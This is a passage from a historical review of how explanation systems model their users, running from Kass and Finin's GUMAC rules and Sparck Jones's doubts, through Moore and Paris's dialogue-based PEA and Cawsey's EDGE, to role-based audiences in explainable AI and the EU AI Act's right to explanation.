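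When asked about his yearly income, the second user says that he earns $35,000. The system has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and how much she earns, and then about dependents and loans. The direct statement rule still fires on his answers, so GUMAC records, for example, that he knows what a car loan is. But he has not volunteered his wife's income, so the relevancy rule provides no evidence that he connects it with the question. The sufficiency rule treats the omission as evidence that he does not make the connection.

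When the first user asks why he should buy growth stocks, the explanation can skip the system's calculations and go straight to the choice of investment. He can accept high risk, which rules out debt securities. Real estate is gaining little value at the time, which leaves stocks, and growth companies offer a high potential return. GUMAC has no evidence that he knows the term "debt securities", so the explanation gives bank securities and treasury bills as examples.

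The second user's explanation has to begin much earlier in the reasoning. Kass and Finin wrote out only the part about his need for income. He has no dependents and no substantial loans, so he has few obligations, which the explanation defines as things he will need to pay for. His earnings, his wife's earnings and their investment income more than cover these, so the new investment does not have to produce regular income, such as interest payments. Further parts would explain the risk he can accept and his need for ready cash before reaching the choice of stocks.

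The example shows how the rules can turn differences in conversation into different explanations, but the evidence that the second user is a novice is weak. The system asked "What is your yearly income?", and he answered the question as worded by giving his own income. An experienced investor who files taxes separately from his wife might give the same answer.

The model of the first user has a similar weakness. The system's plan for calculating yearly income also includes retirement income. He never mentions any, yet Kass and Finin treat him as knowing how the calculation works. Presumably he has no pension and saw no reason to say so. None of the four reasons for silence quite fits someone who omits a figure because it is zero.

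### When the rules misfire

Kass and Finin acknowledged that exceptions to their rules were sometimes easy to find. They wanted the rules to produce the conclusions a reasonable person would draw, including some of the mistaken ones.

Suppose a novice answers the question about investments by reading the terms "certificate of deposit", "savings account" and "checking account" off a bank statement. The direct statement rule fires on each, and GUMAC records that the user knows all three concepts. Concept generalisation then adds bank securities. If the system later has to explain debt securities, it may offer bank securities as a familiar example, even though the user has never seen the term.

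In one such case from the transcripts, a caller told Gross that she had $40,000 "in money market", part of which was coming due. It later became clear that she meant certificates from her bank and did not know of any other money market investments. Using the direct statement rule alone, a system would conclude that she knew about money market investments in general. Kass had a separate rule for ambiguous statements, based on the maxim of manner: if a user says something that could have several meanings, the user probably does not know at least one of them. But that rule works only if the system detects the ambiguity. Both 1987 papers illustrate the direct statement rule with "I have $40,000 in money market", almost exactly what this caller said, and treat its meaning as settled.

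Under another of the 18 rules, the system infers that users who act differently from its advice do not know the reasoning behind it. The rule would have applied to a caller who kept $10,000 in a savings account when such accounts paid far less than money market funds. When Gross asked why she kept so much there, she said that her health was uncertain and she might need the money. Gross still thought a money market fund would be better, and he may have been right, but the system would have recorded only a gap in her knowledge and missed her reason for keeping the money within reach.

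GUMAC's rules produce default assumptions, which the system should hold only until it finds evidence against them. Kass planned to store each belief with its justification so that the program could trace the effects of an error. If the novice with the bank statement asked what a certificate of deposit was, the program could withdraw that entry. Only two known concepts would then support the entry for bank securities, so the program could withdraw that as well. This is an advantage over a stereotype, whose entries have no separate justifications. Correction still depends on the user saying something that reveals the mistake, and a user who is reluctant to look ignorant may not.

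Kass described most of his rules as conservative, meaning they were more likely to miss a belief the user held than to add one the user didn't hold. That is plausible for a rule that records only what a user says, but less so for his proposal to assume that users believe everything the system tells them, since they may not have understood it. TAILOR used the same assumption for its own descriptions.

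### What Kass and Finin built and tested

Kass and Finin implemented the acquisition rules and connected them to an investment advice system with limited knowledge of its subject. They built the advice system with Explainable Expert Systems, the framework that grew out of XPLAIN, because the framework recorded the system's goals and the steps towards them in a form that GUMAC could use. They translated users' sentences into a formal language by hand instead of including a program to understand English. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it removed one of the main sources of error, because the translator decided what terms such as "money market" meant.

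They left out an explanation generator too, but expected that connecting GUMAC to one then under development would take little work.

Kass had proposed two tests using conversations based on the Gross transcripts. One would compare GUMAC's model of each caller with the model that human readers expected an adviser to form, and the other would compare how a system behaved with and without the model. The 1988 paper reports neither comparison and no trial with users. It shows that the rules can build two very different models from two short dialogues, but gives no figures for how many entries in such models are correct. Even good results on the planned tests would not have shown whether the rules work outside personal finance, since Kass developed them from calls on the same subject.

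In 1991 Kass published a longer account of GUMAC, which explained more fully why he had chosen rules of this kind. He argued that earlier methods of implicit acquisition drew too few conclusions to be useful or too many to be trusted. A program that adds to the model only what a user's statements presuppose gains little from each statement, while one that adds everything that follows logically from the user's beliefs will include conclusions the user has never drawn. Kass intended GUMAC's rules to draw only the conclusions that ordinary conversation and behaviour make likely. He also extended his criticism of direct questions to systems that let users edit their own models, because both give users extra work. As in 1988, he illustrated the rules with two long dialogues between users and an investment adviser.

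## Unreliable user models and explanation by dialogue, 1984–1993

While Kass was developing GUMAC, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones was arguing that programs would soon reach the limit of what they could usefully learn about their users. She first made this argument in a technical report in 1984. In *Realism about user modelling*, Sparck Jones (1989) imagined systems that understood unrestricted English and could store and reason about whatever they learned, which no system of the time could do. She concluded that even these systems would meet "early limits", because a conversation provides weak evidence about the person having it.

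### Whose properties, and for what purpose

Sparck Jones used the word "patient" for the person a system's decision is about, even outside medicine, and "agent" for the person who operates the system. When a nurse types a sick man's symptoms into a diagnosis program, the man is the patient and the nurse is the agent. Someone who consults a diet program at home is both. An engineer using an industrial design system is an agent with no human patient, because the decisions are about machines.

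She also separated decision properties, which bear on the decision the system is built to make, from all other facts about a person. Political beliefs would be a decision property for a program that advised people how to vote, but not for an arithmetic tutor. Agents have no decision properties, since the decision isn't about them.

A system can use what it knows about people for three purposes:

- **Effectiveness:** reaching the correct decision.
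- **Efficiency:** reaching it economically, for example by ordering the most informative medical tests first.
- **Acceptability:** presenting it in a way that people can understand and, if possible, like.

Explanation is mostly a matter of acceptability, which weakens the case for the user models that Kass and Finin wanted. Effectiveness is essential, but it depends directly only on the patient's decision properties, which the system has to collect anyway. Sparck Jones thought acceptability could matter a great deal in practice, but a system can reach a correct decision without it. Acceptability also depends on facts that the decision doesn't require, such as whether the user knows a technical term.

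### The widow and the clerk

Her main example is an imaginary system that calculates social-security benefits. The patient is an 89-year-old widow who uses a wheelchair. She is poor, Catholic and honest, has bad eyesight, distrusts officials, and believes that benefits depend mainly on age. The agent is an experienced clerk who thinks the system favours women too much.

A system that knew all this could use most of it. The widow's disability affects the amount she is due, suggests which benefits to check first, and helps explain the result. The system could correct her belief about age and direct her to leaflets in large print. For the clerk, it could cite the relevant regulations and point out that the applicant's sex played no part in the calculation.

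But the system starts out knowing none of it, and has only what the clerk types:

| What the clerk types | What the system might infer | What else could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Her pension is £17.03, and a priest sometimes gives her £2 | She is honest | She likes to be exact |
| The same answer | She is Catholic | Other churches have priests too |
| Nothing about her housing | She doesn't know that it matters | She is hiding it, or she distrusts the clerk and answers only what he asks |
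| She "says" she gets this pension, and her clothes "seem" worn | The clerk is hostile to her | He is being careful, because he can't judge old women's clothes |

The system can test some of these guesses. It tells the clerk to ask the widow whether she owns her home, and to add that the system may be able to help her even if she does, in case she has kept quiet out of distrust. Other guesses become only slightly more certain as evidence accumulates. The exact pence, the gifts and a later mention of her daughter's visits all suggest that she is honest, but each is very weak evidence. Everything the system learns about the widow also passes through the clerk, who may distort it.

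Sparck Jones's example shows how many ways a short remark can be interpreted, and the same difficulty arose in GUMAC whenever a user left something out. Because she invented both people and everything they say, the example can't show how often such inferences would be wrong.

Sparck Jones also had some evidence from real conversations. Nicholas Belkin, Helen Brooks and Penny Daniels had analysed interviews in which library staff tried to find out what literature people needed. She inferred from the transcripts that even human beings may find it impossible, or not worth the trouble, to model another person in much detail.

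### When modelling is worth the effort

Sparck Jones still thought users' decision properties were worth a lot of effort to model, because the advice will be wrong without them. These properties also tend to be connected, so a system can use one to work out or check another. She used this to explain why tutoring programs had succeeded with user models. In tutoring, the decision property is what the pupil knows, and a narrow subject such as solving equations limits the mistakes that could explain a wrong answer.

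Other properties rarely have such connections. Religion and poor eyesight might both be useful to the social-security system, but neither helps predict the other, and the system has no reason to look for either. If the system had a record that the widow was Catholic, it could suggest that she discuss a disappointing result with her priest. But her religion is hard to find out and seldom useful, so Sparck Jones would not have the system try. The system would investigate the widow's honesty only if her figures were inadequate or obviously inconsistent.

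Sparck Jones advised being conservative even with decision properties. In another example, someone asks a travel program about going to Istanbul by train. They may want to save money, enjoy the journey or avoid flying. If the program guesses that money is the reason, it might warn that even the train costs $100, and if it guesses pleasure, it might suggest the Orient Express. Either reply will seem odd if the guess is wrong, but asking about motives may annoy someone who just wants a train. She preferred to list the trains with their times and prices and let travellers choose, since they know their own reasons.

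### Replies that need no guess about the user

Sparck Jones (1991), in *Tailoring output to the user*, applied the same thinking to the wording of replies. She wrote pairs of replies, one that relied on a guess about the user and one that did not.

In one example, a gardener in western Scotland asks whether peonies and ranunculus need a lot of watering. The gardener may dislike watering, be unable to afford the water, or be unable to carry heavy cans. A short reply would suit one of these concerns but might miss the others. The neutral reply, which is a few words longer and covers all three, is that the plants need water only in very dry weather, which is rare in that area, and then only a light sprinkle each day.

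Another pair of instructions is for the operator of an industrial plant. The first, to close a valve if the flow is "abnormally lumpy", relies on the operator's experience. The neutral version is to close it if any lump is larger than a hand or the gaps between bursts last more than three seconds. Sparck Jones accepted that the looser instruction might give finer control, but only if the system had judged the operator's ability correctly.

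She summed up her position as "the user is his inputs", meaning that a system should work from the decision properties and what people have said to it, without looking for the person behind the words. She objected to strong personalisation itself, which she called a "misconceived aim", and not just to the limits of the technology. People adjust to one another's status and authority, which computers are unlikely to detect. In many everyday dealings, such as buying something in a shop, people manage well without knowing much about each other.

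The neutral replies are convincing within their limits, but most deal with motives, and one sentence can often cover several motives. Differences in knowledge, such as those between the tenant and the surveyor, are harder to cover. Sparck Jones partly allowed for this by letting a system assume a general level of knowledge, or check at the start which of a few types the user belonged to.

Her objection applies most strongly to a system that gives everyone the same advice and collects facts about users only to explain it better, as in Kass and Finin's example of the two investors. It applies less to ADVISOR, because the goals that program inferred changed its advice and were therefore decision properties. She also treated TAILOR as a special case, since its main decision was which description to give.

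### Why people can explain with poor models

A group working on expert systems in California agreed that user models would be unreliable, but looked for a way to compensate for the errors. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) argued that explaining requires a dialogue, which expert systems could not take part in. The systems could not clarify an explanation that the user had misunderstood, or answer a follow-up question in light of what they had already said. Johanna Moore then worked with Cécile Paris, who had built TAILOR. Their paper *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) cited Sparck Jones's doubts and proposed dialogue as the remedy.

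They began with how people explain things to each other. Moore had transcribed a conversation between a student and a teacher about programming a calculator. The program had to keep a list of operators, and the teacher suggested giving each a code number, such as 1 for plus and 2 for minus. The student objected that plus and minus were both 1. He had confused the codes with precedence numbers, which determine the order in which a calculator carries out operations. The teacher explained the difference, and the student answered "Oh... uh... uh...". The teacher took this as a sign that the student was having trouble and offered another method.

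With an accurate model of this student, the teacher would have prevented the confusion. The conversation worked because the teacher kept adjusting to the student's reactions, even when a reaction was only a mumble.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, proposed a strategy along these lines called "maximum presumption". The speaker presumes that the listener knows everything necessary to understand, and the listener asks questions if that is false. The speaker then doesn't need to question the listener first or build a model of them. Gilbert argued for this from introspection. He thought that people mostly "just talk and hope for the best", except in special situations such as teaching.

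Other research suggests that human advisers do a little more than that, starting with a rough model of the person and correcting it often. Moore and Paris cite studies by Falzon and Cahour in which experts quickly assigned a stereotype to the person they were advising, refined it as the conversation went on, and replaced it if the person's reactions showed that it was wrong.

### How the Lisp adviser derived its advice

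Moore and Paris demonstrated their approach in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. The user submitted a program and chose what to improve, such as readability or maintainability. PEA dealt only with style and did not analyze what the program was for.

One of its suggestions was to replace the instruction SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETQ can store it only in a simple variable, a storage location named by a symbol such as X. SETF can also store it in other places, such as the first position in a list. Lisp programmers call all these places generalised variables.

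An ordinary expert system might have contained the rule "replace SETQ with SETF" and no reason for it. PEA had the reason because its builders used Explainable Expert Systems (EES), the framework that developed from XPLAIN. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes how EES derived the suggestion from general knowledge:

1. The goal is to make the program easier to maintain. A general plan for improving any characteristic of a program is to apply the changes that improve it.
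2. EES has no method for applying all such changes at once. It divides them into local changes, which concern a single expression, and distributed changes, which require looking at several parts of the program.
3. EES has a definition of a change that makes a program easier to maintain: the new instruction has a more general use than the old one. It restates the goal for local changes in these terms.
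4. It then looks for individual changes that fit the definition. Replacing SETQ with SETF is one of them.

EES recorded each step in a design history, and PEA drew its explanations from that history. Paris acknowledged that some programmers would not agree that this change makes a program easier to maintain. She thought giving the reason was especially important for them, because it let them see why the system had suggested the change.

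According to Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, developers also used the framework for subjects other than Lisp. They built systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and one that helped physicians treat patients in cardiac intensive care. Many of the explanation methods carried over from one subject to another. Moore and Paris list faithfulness first among their requirements for explanations. PEA could change which reasons it gave and how it worded them, but it took them all from the knowledge it had used to reach its advice.

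### How it planned an explanation

PEA planned each explanation to achieve a communicative goal, which is a change in what the user knows, believes or wants to do. Examples are that the user understands a concept, or that the user is persuaded to make a change. For each kind of goal, the program had one or more plan operators, which work like recipes. An operator has up to four parts:

- **Effect:** the goal that the operator can achieve.
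- **Constraints:** the conditions under which it is suitable.
- **Nucleus:** the main thing to convey.
- **Satellites:** supporting material, which may be required or optional.

One operator is for persuading the user to do something. Its constraints are that the action is a step towards a goal and that the user has that goal. Its nucleus motivates the action by referring to the goal, and it has no satellites. Another operator is for getting the user to want to do something. Its nucleus recommends the action, and its optional satellites persuade the user and make sure the user is able to do it. The planner broke goals down in this way until only simple acts remained, such as informing or recommending, and a separate program put these into English.

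The planner treated the expert system's knowledge as reliable and rejected any operator whose constraints conflicted with it. It treated the user model as unreliable, so if an operator required the user to have a certain goal or know a certain concept, and the model had no record of it, the planner could assume that the constraint held. It then recorded the assumption in the text plan, along with what each part of the explanation was meant to achieve and which alternatives were available.

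Often several operators were suitable, and the planner chose among them by adding up weighted scores:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

The five scores (s₁ to s₅) measured how many assumptions an operator required, how many concepts it used that the user already knew, how many it used that had already come up, how specific it was, and how much text it would produce. The planner scaled each score to a maximum of 1. The designers set the weights (w₁ to w₅) by hand, from −1 to 1. A weight of −0.9 on assumptions made the planner strongly avoid them.

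In verbose mode, PEA defined every term that the user model did not list as known. In terse mode, it used such terms without defining them, recorded its assumption that the user knew them, and left the user to ask about any that were unclear.

### Recovering from "Huh?"

Moore and Paris illustrate terse mode with a conversation about SETQ. PEA starts the user model with ten entries that it applies to everybody, including knowledge of what a storage location is. It then identifies the Lisp functions in the user's program and from them adds eight concepts that the user presumably knows, including simple variables. When the user asks for better readability and maintainability, PEA adds these two goals, bringing the user model to 20 entries.

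PEA recommends replacing (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1), and the user types "Why?". To persuade the user, the planner needs a goal that the replacement serves. The design history contains six such goals, ranging from making this kind of replacement to improving the whole program. According to the user model, the user has two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. The planner picks easier maintenance because it is more specific. PEA then explains that the replacement makes the program easier to maintain because SETF has a more general use, since it can assign a value to any generalised variable, while SETQ works only for simple ones.

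The user model has no entry for generalised variables, but PEA uses the term and records in the text plan the assumption that the user knows it.

The user types "Huh?". This gives no hint of what was unclear, but the text plan contains an assumption that may have been wrong, so the planner adopts the goal of explaining what a generalised variable is. It finds three suitable operators:

| Way of describing the concept | New assumptions | Known concepts used | Score for known concepts |
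|---|---|---|---|
| State what class of thing it belongs to | 0 | 2 | 2/4 |
| Generalise from something familiar | 0 | 4 | 4/4 |
| Give examples | 0 | 2 | 2/4 |

The other scores are equal in this example, so the planner selects generalisation. PEA starts with simple variables, which are storage locations named by symbols. It then extends the idea to locations named by any access function, which is a function that retrieves a stored item.

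The user types "Huh?" again. This time the explanation rested on no recorded assumptions, so the planner concludes that its way of describing the concept has failed. Its rule for this situation is to try examples next. PEA gives two, the car and the cdr of a cons, which are the two halves of a pair in Lisp. It selects them because the user's program used the functions that retrieve them.

The text plan also helped PEA interpret questions. Paris describes another version of the conversation, in which PEA has just told the user that replacing SETQ with SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and the user asks "Why?". MYCIN would have explained why it wanted to make the program easier to maintain. PEA uses its record of the explanation to identify the statement the user is most probably asking about, which is the latest one, and explains why the replacement makes the program easier to maintain.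 PEA needs a record of the conversation to do this, but no information about the user.

### The user model that remained

PEA still had an explicit user model, an overlay model with entries for the user's goals, the concepts and facts the user knew, and what the user could do. EES also had stereotypes for system developers, experts in the subject and novices. For digital circuits, the novice stereotype included the concept of an output but not of an output terminal. A developer could get an explanation that followed the system's reasoning closely, while other users got a summary. Somebody had to specify the stereotype at the start, because the program could not identify a novice from the conversation.

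In the "Huh?" example, PEA relied heavily on its user model. It could identify generalised variables as the likely problem because it had already inferred from the user's program that the user knew about assigning, values and simple variables. If it had started with only the ten entries that apply to everyone, the user's knowledge of all four concepts would have been an assumption, and PEA could not have told from "Huh?" alone which one to explain. The model also supplied the comparison with simple variables, the two examples and the goal that PEA appealed to.

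Dialogue made up for gaps in the user model better than for errors in it. Moore and Paris consider a model that wrongly lists generalised variables as known. PEA would record no assumption, so it would try to plan the whole explanation again. If it found no other way to explain, it would show a menu of further questions, including one about the meaning of "generalised variable". Users could still reach the answer, but they would have to identify the difficulty themselves.

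Dialogue also could not help people who misunderstood an explanation without noticing. A tenant who thinks the dew point is the hour when dew forms may accept an explanation of condensation and ask nothing further. PEA's designers did not try to detect beliefs that conflicted with the system's knowledge. They suggested that if PEA explained a concept and the user asked nothing more about it, the system could record the concept as known, which would have stored this tenant's mistake as knowledge. But during a conversation, the program they built added to its user model only what users told it in answer to its questions. Moore and Paris thought that somebody should first study what people's follow-up questions, or the lack of them, indicate.

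Their work undermines the strongest reading of the 1988 argument, that a system must have a good model of each user before it can explain well to different users. PEA could begin with a poor model, or even none, and recover from many of its mistakes. Moore and Paris rejected dependence on a complete and correct user model, but they did not think systems could do without user models. They wrote that knowledge about the user was "necessary" for explanations that people would find relevant and understandable, and they planned to add Kass's rules for acquiring it.

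### Updating the model during the explanation

Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which she developed at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1980s, also relied on dialogue, but used it to improve the user model during the explanation. EDGE taught people how simple electronic circuits work. Cawsey studied how instructors explain circuits and turned her findings into a grammar for explanations, which Gilbert's review reproduces. To explain a component, for instance, EDGE could describe it, explain its behaviour and then summarise. It could base the description on the component's type, function and parts, or on an analogy with another component.

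EDGE planned the topics in advance and worked out the details as it went. After each sentence it paused so that the user could choose a response from a menu. If the user asked about something that was due later, EDGE could reply that it would cover the topic shortly, but it answered at once if the user insisted.

EDGE updated its user model from these exchanges. It also drew conclusions from the relations between concepts and from an estimate of the user's expertise. It could revise that estimate during the explanation if it was wrong, and the updated model influenced how EDGE planned the rest.

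Moore and Paris thought this suited teaching, where the system has a curriculum to cover. People who consult an expert system want advice, and ask for explanations only when they need them, so PEA could not plan so far ahead. Moore and Paris expected a complete system to need both methods. Researchers are still developing models that change during an explanation. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) presents one that considers users' attentiveness and mental load as well as their expertise, and criticises earlier work for ignoring how uncertain such estimates are.

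Designers of tutoring programs also had to decide how much to find out about the learner. Lecture slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, quote a maxim of John Self, who worked on student models: "Don't diagnose what you can't treat". According to the slides, this means a program should distinguish two states of a learner's knowledge only if it would respond to them differently. In the damp example, a system that will define the dew point for people who don't know the term has reason to find out whether someone knows it, but not how they learned it, because the explanation would be the same. Sparck Jones's rule about the widow's religion is similar, except that she also considered the effort of finding out.

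### Whether users would ask

Follow-up questions can compensate for a poor user model only if people ask them. Gilbert reviewed studies of this and found that explanation ran through the whole conversation when people advised one another, but that people seldom asked a computer for explanations. They seldom asked even in experiments by Rogers in which a hidden person played the part of the computer, so the poor quality of real systems can't be the only reason. Gilbert suggested that people may not expect a computer to explain itself helpfully, and that talking to one is an odd social situation.

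This is a serious problem for an argument based on conversations between people. Moore and Swartout made asking easier with an interface that let users point to part of an explanation and choose from a menu of questions about it. That would help people who could not put their difficulty into words, but not necessarily those who did not think of asking a computer.

Moore, Swartout and Paris had good evidence that human advisers recover from misunderstandings through dialogue, and their program, PEA, showed that a computer could do something similar. They did not report whether the dialogue helped people understand PEA's advice better. In *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, a review of Moore's book about the system, Cawsey (1995) recommended the book warmly but remarked on the "notable absence" of any discussion of evaluation. She also criticised the presumption that adapting explanations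 to the user must make them more effective. She said that most researchers in the field, herself included, had also failed to evaluate their systems, and she called for user studies comparing adaptive systems with non-adaptive ones.

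## Explainable AI and explanations for different roles, 2016–2026

Expert systems lost favour in the early 1990s, and interest in explaining them was already fading when Cawsey called for user studies. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) call the following two decades an "Explainability Winter". Some researchers kept working on explanation, for example in tutoring programs and programs that reason about probabilities. The subject revived in the mid-2010s as explainable AI, or XAI, but for a different kind of system.

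### Models without rules

Experts and programmers wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. A training program produces a machine-learning model by adjusting numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large collection of past examples. A deep neural network has millions of parameters or more, and its closest equivalent to a rule trace is an enormous list of multiplications and additions. Wallis and Shortliffe could shorten or lengthen a chain of causes to suit the reader, but a neural network has no such chain, so researchers first had to find a way to get any explanation at all.

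Many explainable AI methods are post-hoc, meaning they derive an explanation from a model that is already trained. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions to the field and sorted these methods by what they produce. Some score how much each input matters, some build a simpler model that imitates the original, and some find similar examples. Others produce a local explanation, which covers only cases close to the one in question. LIME, a well-known local method from 2016, makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights indicate which inputs mattered most.

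Take an invented lender whose model estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay. The lender refuses anyone at 20% or above. One applicant gets an estimate of 24%, and an analyst changes the application one item at a time to see what difference it makes:

| Change to the application | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Card debt of €3,000 instead of €6,000 | 17% |
| Three years in the present job instead of one | 21% |
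| Monthly income of €2,700 instead of €2,400 | 22% |
| An address in the next district | 18% |

These figures accurately show how the model responds but not how it produced the 24%, so they are less faithful than MYCIN's account of the rules it had used. They could also leave out the effect of changing two items together. Mueller and colleagues warned that the new systems might struggle to match even the explanations that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

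### Researchers explaining to themselves

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) complained that most researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They borrowed the idea from Alan Cooper, who had blamed badly designed software on programmers designing for people like themselves. They argued that experts on a model are poorly placed to judge what makes a good explanation of it for anyone else.

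To support this, they checked the 23 articles on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded a survey of psychological research and five articles they judged to be off topic, which left 17. Of these, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, four cited some, and one based its method on it. They could not classify the remaining article. Four of the 17 tested their explanations with data on human behaviour and ten did not. The other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test.

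Miller and colleagues called the check light, and it measures their complaint only indirectly, because a researcher can ignore psychology and still write for the right audience. For example, the paper that introduced LIME scored zero for using social science, although it reported a series of experiments with people. Interviews with organisations that used explanation methods gave more direct evidence. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports that mainly engineers and data scientists used local explanations, to check models before release, and that end users rarely saw them.

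Miller and colleagues' remedy was to learn from philosophy and the social sciences. They stressed that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two selected causes, and follow Grice's maxims when they explain. Kass and Finin had used contrast classes and Grice's maxims three decades earlier. Miller and colleagues mention that explanation was important in expert systems but do not cite Kass and Finin.

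### Lists of roles

Attention to the audience returned mainly through lists of the people who might want an explanation. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking who has to interpret it. They defined six roles:

- **Creators** build or own the system.
- **Operators** give it inputs and receive its outputs.
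- **Executors** make decisions using those outputs.
- **Decision-subjects** are the people the decisions affect.
- **Data-subjects** are the people whose personal data trained the system.
- **Examiners** audit or investigate it.

One person can have several roles. Someone planning a drive with a phone app is the operator, the executor and the decision-subject.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin their definition of explainable AI with "Given an audience" and require a system to produce details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. By this definition, the same model can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. Their example is logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that specialists can read directly but others may need charts or other aids to understand. They also match the goals of explanation to audiences, pairing fairness, for example,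 with regulators and the people a decision affects.

The lists differ. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) applies the word "user" to everyone involved in a process that uses AI, including a company's director and its clients. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, divide these people into users, deployers and affected parties, and add developers and regulators. A loan applicant is therefore a user on the first list, an affected party on the second and a decision-subject on Tomsett's.

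Langer and colleagues also drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 things that people might want from a system, such as fairness, privacy and usability. Most of these publications claimed, without testing it, that explanations would help. Where a publication did not name the people who wanted something, Langer and colleagues chose a class of people themselves, mostly by common sense. Their table is a reasonable starting point for research, but it is weak evidence of what any class of people wants.

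### One refused loan, three roles

In Tomsett and colleagues' version of a loan application, the lender's staff who deal with customers are operators, their seniors who set the lending policy are executors, the applicant is the decision-subject, and officials from the financial regulator are examiners. The invented refusal could lead to quite different explanations for three of them:

| Role | What they want to find out | What the explanation could say |
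|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (operator) | Whether the inputs are right and what to tell the customer | Card debt has the largest effect of the items tested, so check that the €6,000 is up to date |
| Applicant (decision-subject) | Why the lender refused, and what would change the result | With €3,000 of card debt and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 17%, which is below the limit |
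| Regulator (examiner) | Whether the lender treats applicants lawfully | How many of last year's refusals would have been approvals with an address in another district |

The regulator's explanation requires data on many applications, which the applicant does not have and the loan officer does not need. Giving everyone all three explanations would not help much, because each answers a different question. ADVISOR's reasons for taking a course likewise answered different questions.

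People in these roles also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. An applicant who learns that an address in the next district would bring approval might apply using a cousin's address. But if the lender leaves the address out of the explanation, the applicant loses the one fact that might show the refusal was unfair. The sentence about card debt is true and useful to someone who wants to reapply, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to complain.

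Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and a person being able to tell whether it is. An explanation can directly help the person tell. Telling the applicant about the effect of the address would not make the model fairer, although it could lead someone to correct the model.

### A role is a stereotype

In 1980s terms, these roles are stereotypes, because everyone who applies for a loan gets the explanation written for applicants. Langer and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote, where they write that they cannot consider each person individually and so treat people as representative members of their class.

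Roles do avoid one of the main problems with stereotypes, which is that GRUNDY and KNOME had to infer a user's stereotype from a few words or questions. A lender already knows who applied for the loan and who works at the counter. Roles also give some information about people's goals. And because a lender needs only a few versions of each explanation, its staff can check them and test them on people before anyone relies on them, which is much harder when a program writes a different explanation for every person.

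A role leaves out most of what Kass and Finin wanted a user model to contain. Suppose three people have the same role of applicant. The first spent 20 years in a bank's credit department and may find the sentence about card debt too simple. The second has never borrowed before and may not know what "default" means. The third may understand the sentence perfectly but want to contest the decision instead of paying off a card.

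Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, criticise lists of roles for mixing up what people know with what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a medical model on one list, although they differ greatly in medical knowledge. People in different roles can also share a need. A lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects does, and people who know nothing about machine learning may be the first to notice a model's errors.

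Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, which includes society and culture. This gives nine combinations. The former bank employee has instrumental knowledge of lending, and someone who has seen lenders turn down one neighbour after another has personal knowledge of the setting. On a scale from novice to expert, the second person would be a novice.

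Needs have three levels: two long-term goals, seven objectives below them, and five tasks that serve the objectives. The goals are understanding the model and trusting it. The objectives include improving the model, justifying an action and contesting a decision. One task, such as judging whether a prediction is reliable, can serve several objectives. The loan officer and the applicant might both want to judge whether the 24% is reliable, the officer to decide how much weight to give it and the applicant to challenge it.

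Suresh and colleagues applied their scheme to 58 papers about interpretability. They found practical knowledge of machine learning in 23 papers, more than any other combination. Debugging or improving a model came up in 21 papers and contesting a decision in only seven. They also found the aim of persuading the user in the papers, but left it out because it serves the company that deploys the system and not the person using it. Kass and Finin, by contrast, had made being convincing one of their three criteria for a good explanation.

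The scheme would help a designer notice that applicants differ, but it gives a system no way to find out which kind of applicant it is dealing with. It therefore makes the stereotypes more specific but does not replace them. Some systems still use broad roles. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes one that presents the evidence behind a single medical prediction differently to clinicians, patients and data scientists.

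### What official texts require

Official standards and laws also define audiences by group. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes P7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE that defines five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four non-binding principles of explainable AI. One is that explanations should be meaningful, which means the intended recipients can understand them. NIST accepts that different groups may need different explanations and that a person's needs change with experience. Another principle requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system reached its output, a requirement missing from Kass and Finin's criteria.

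Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system has to provide the explanation, even if a member of its staff made the final decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

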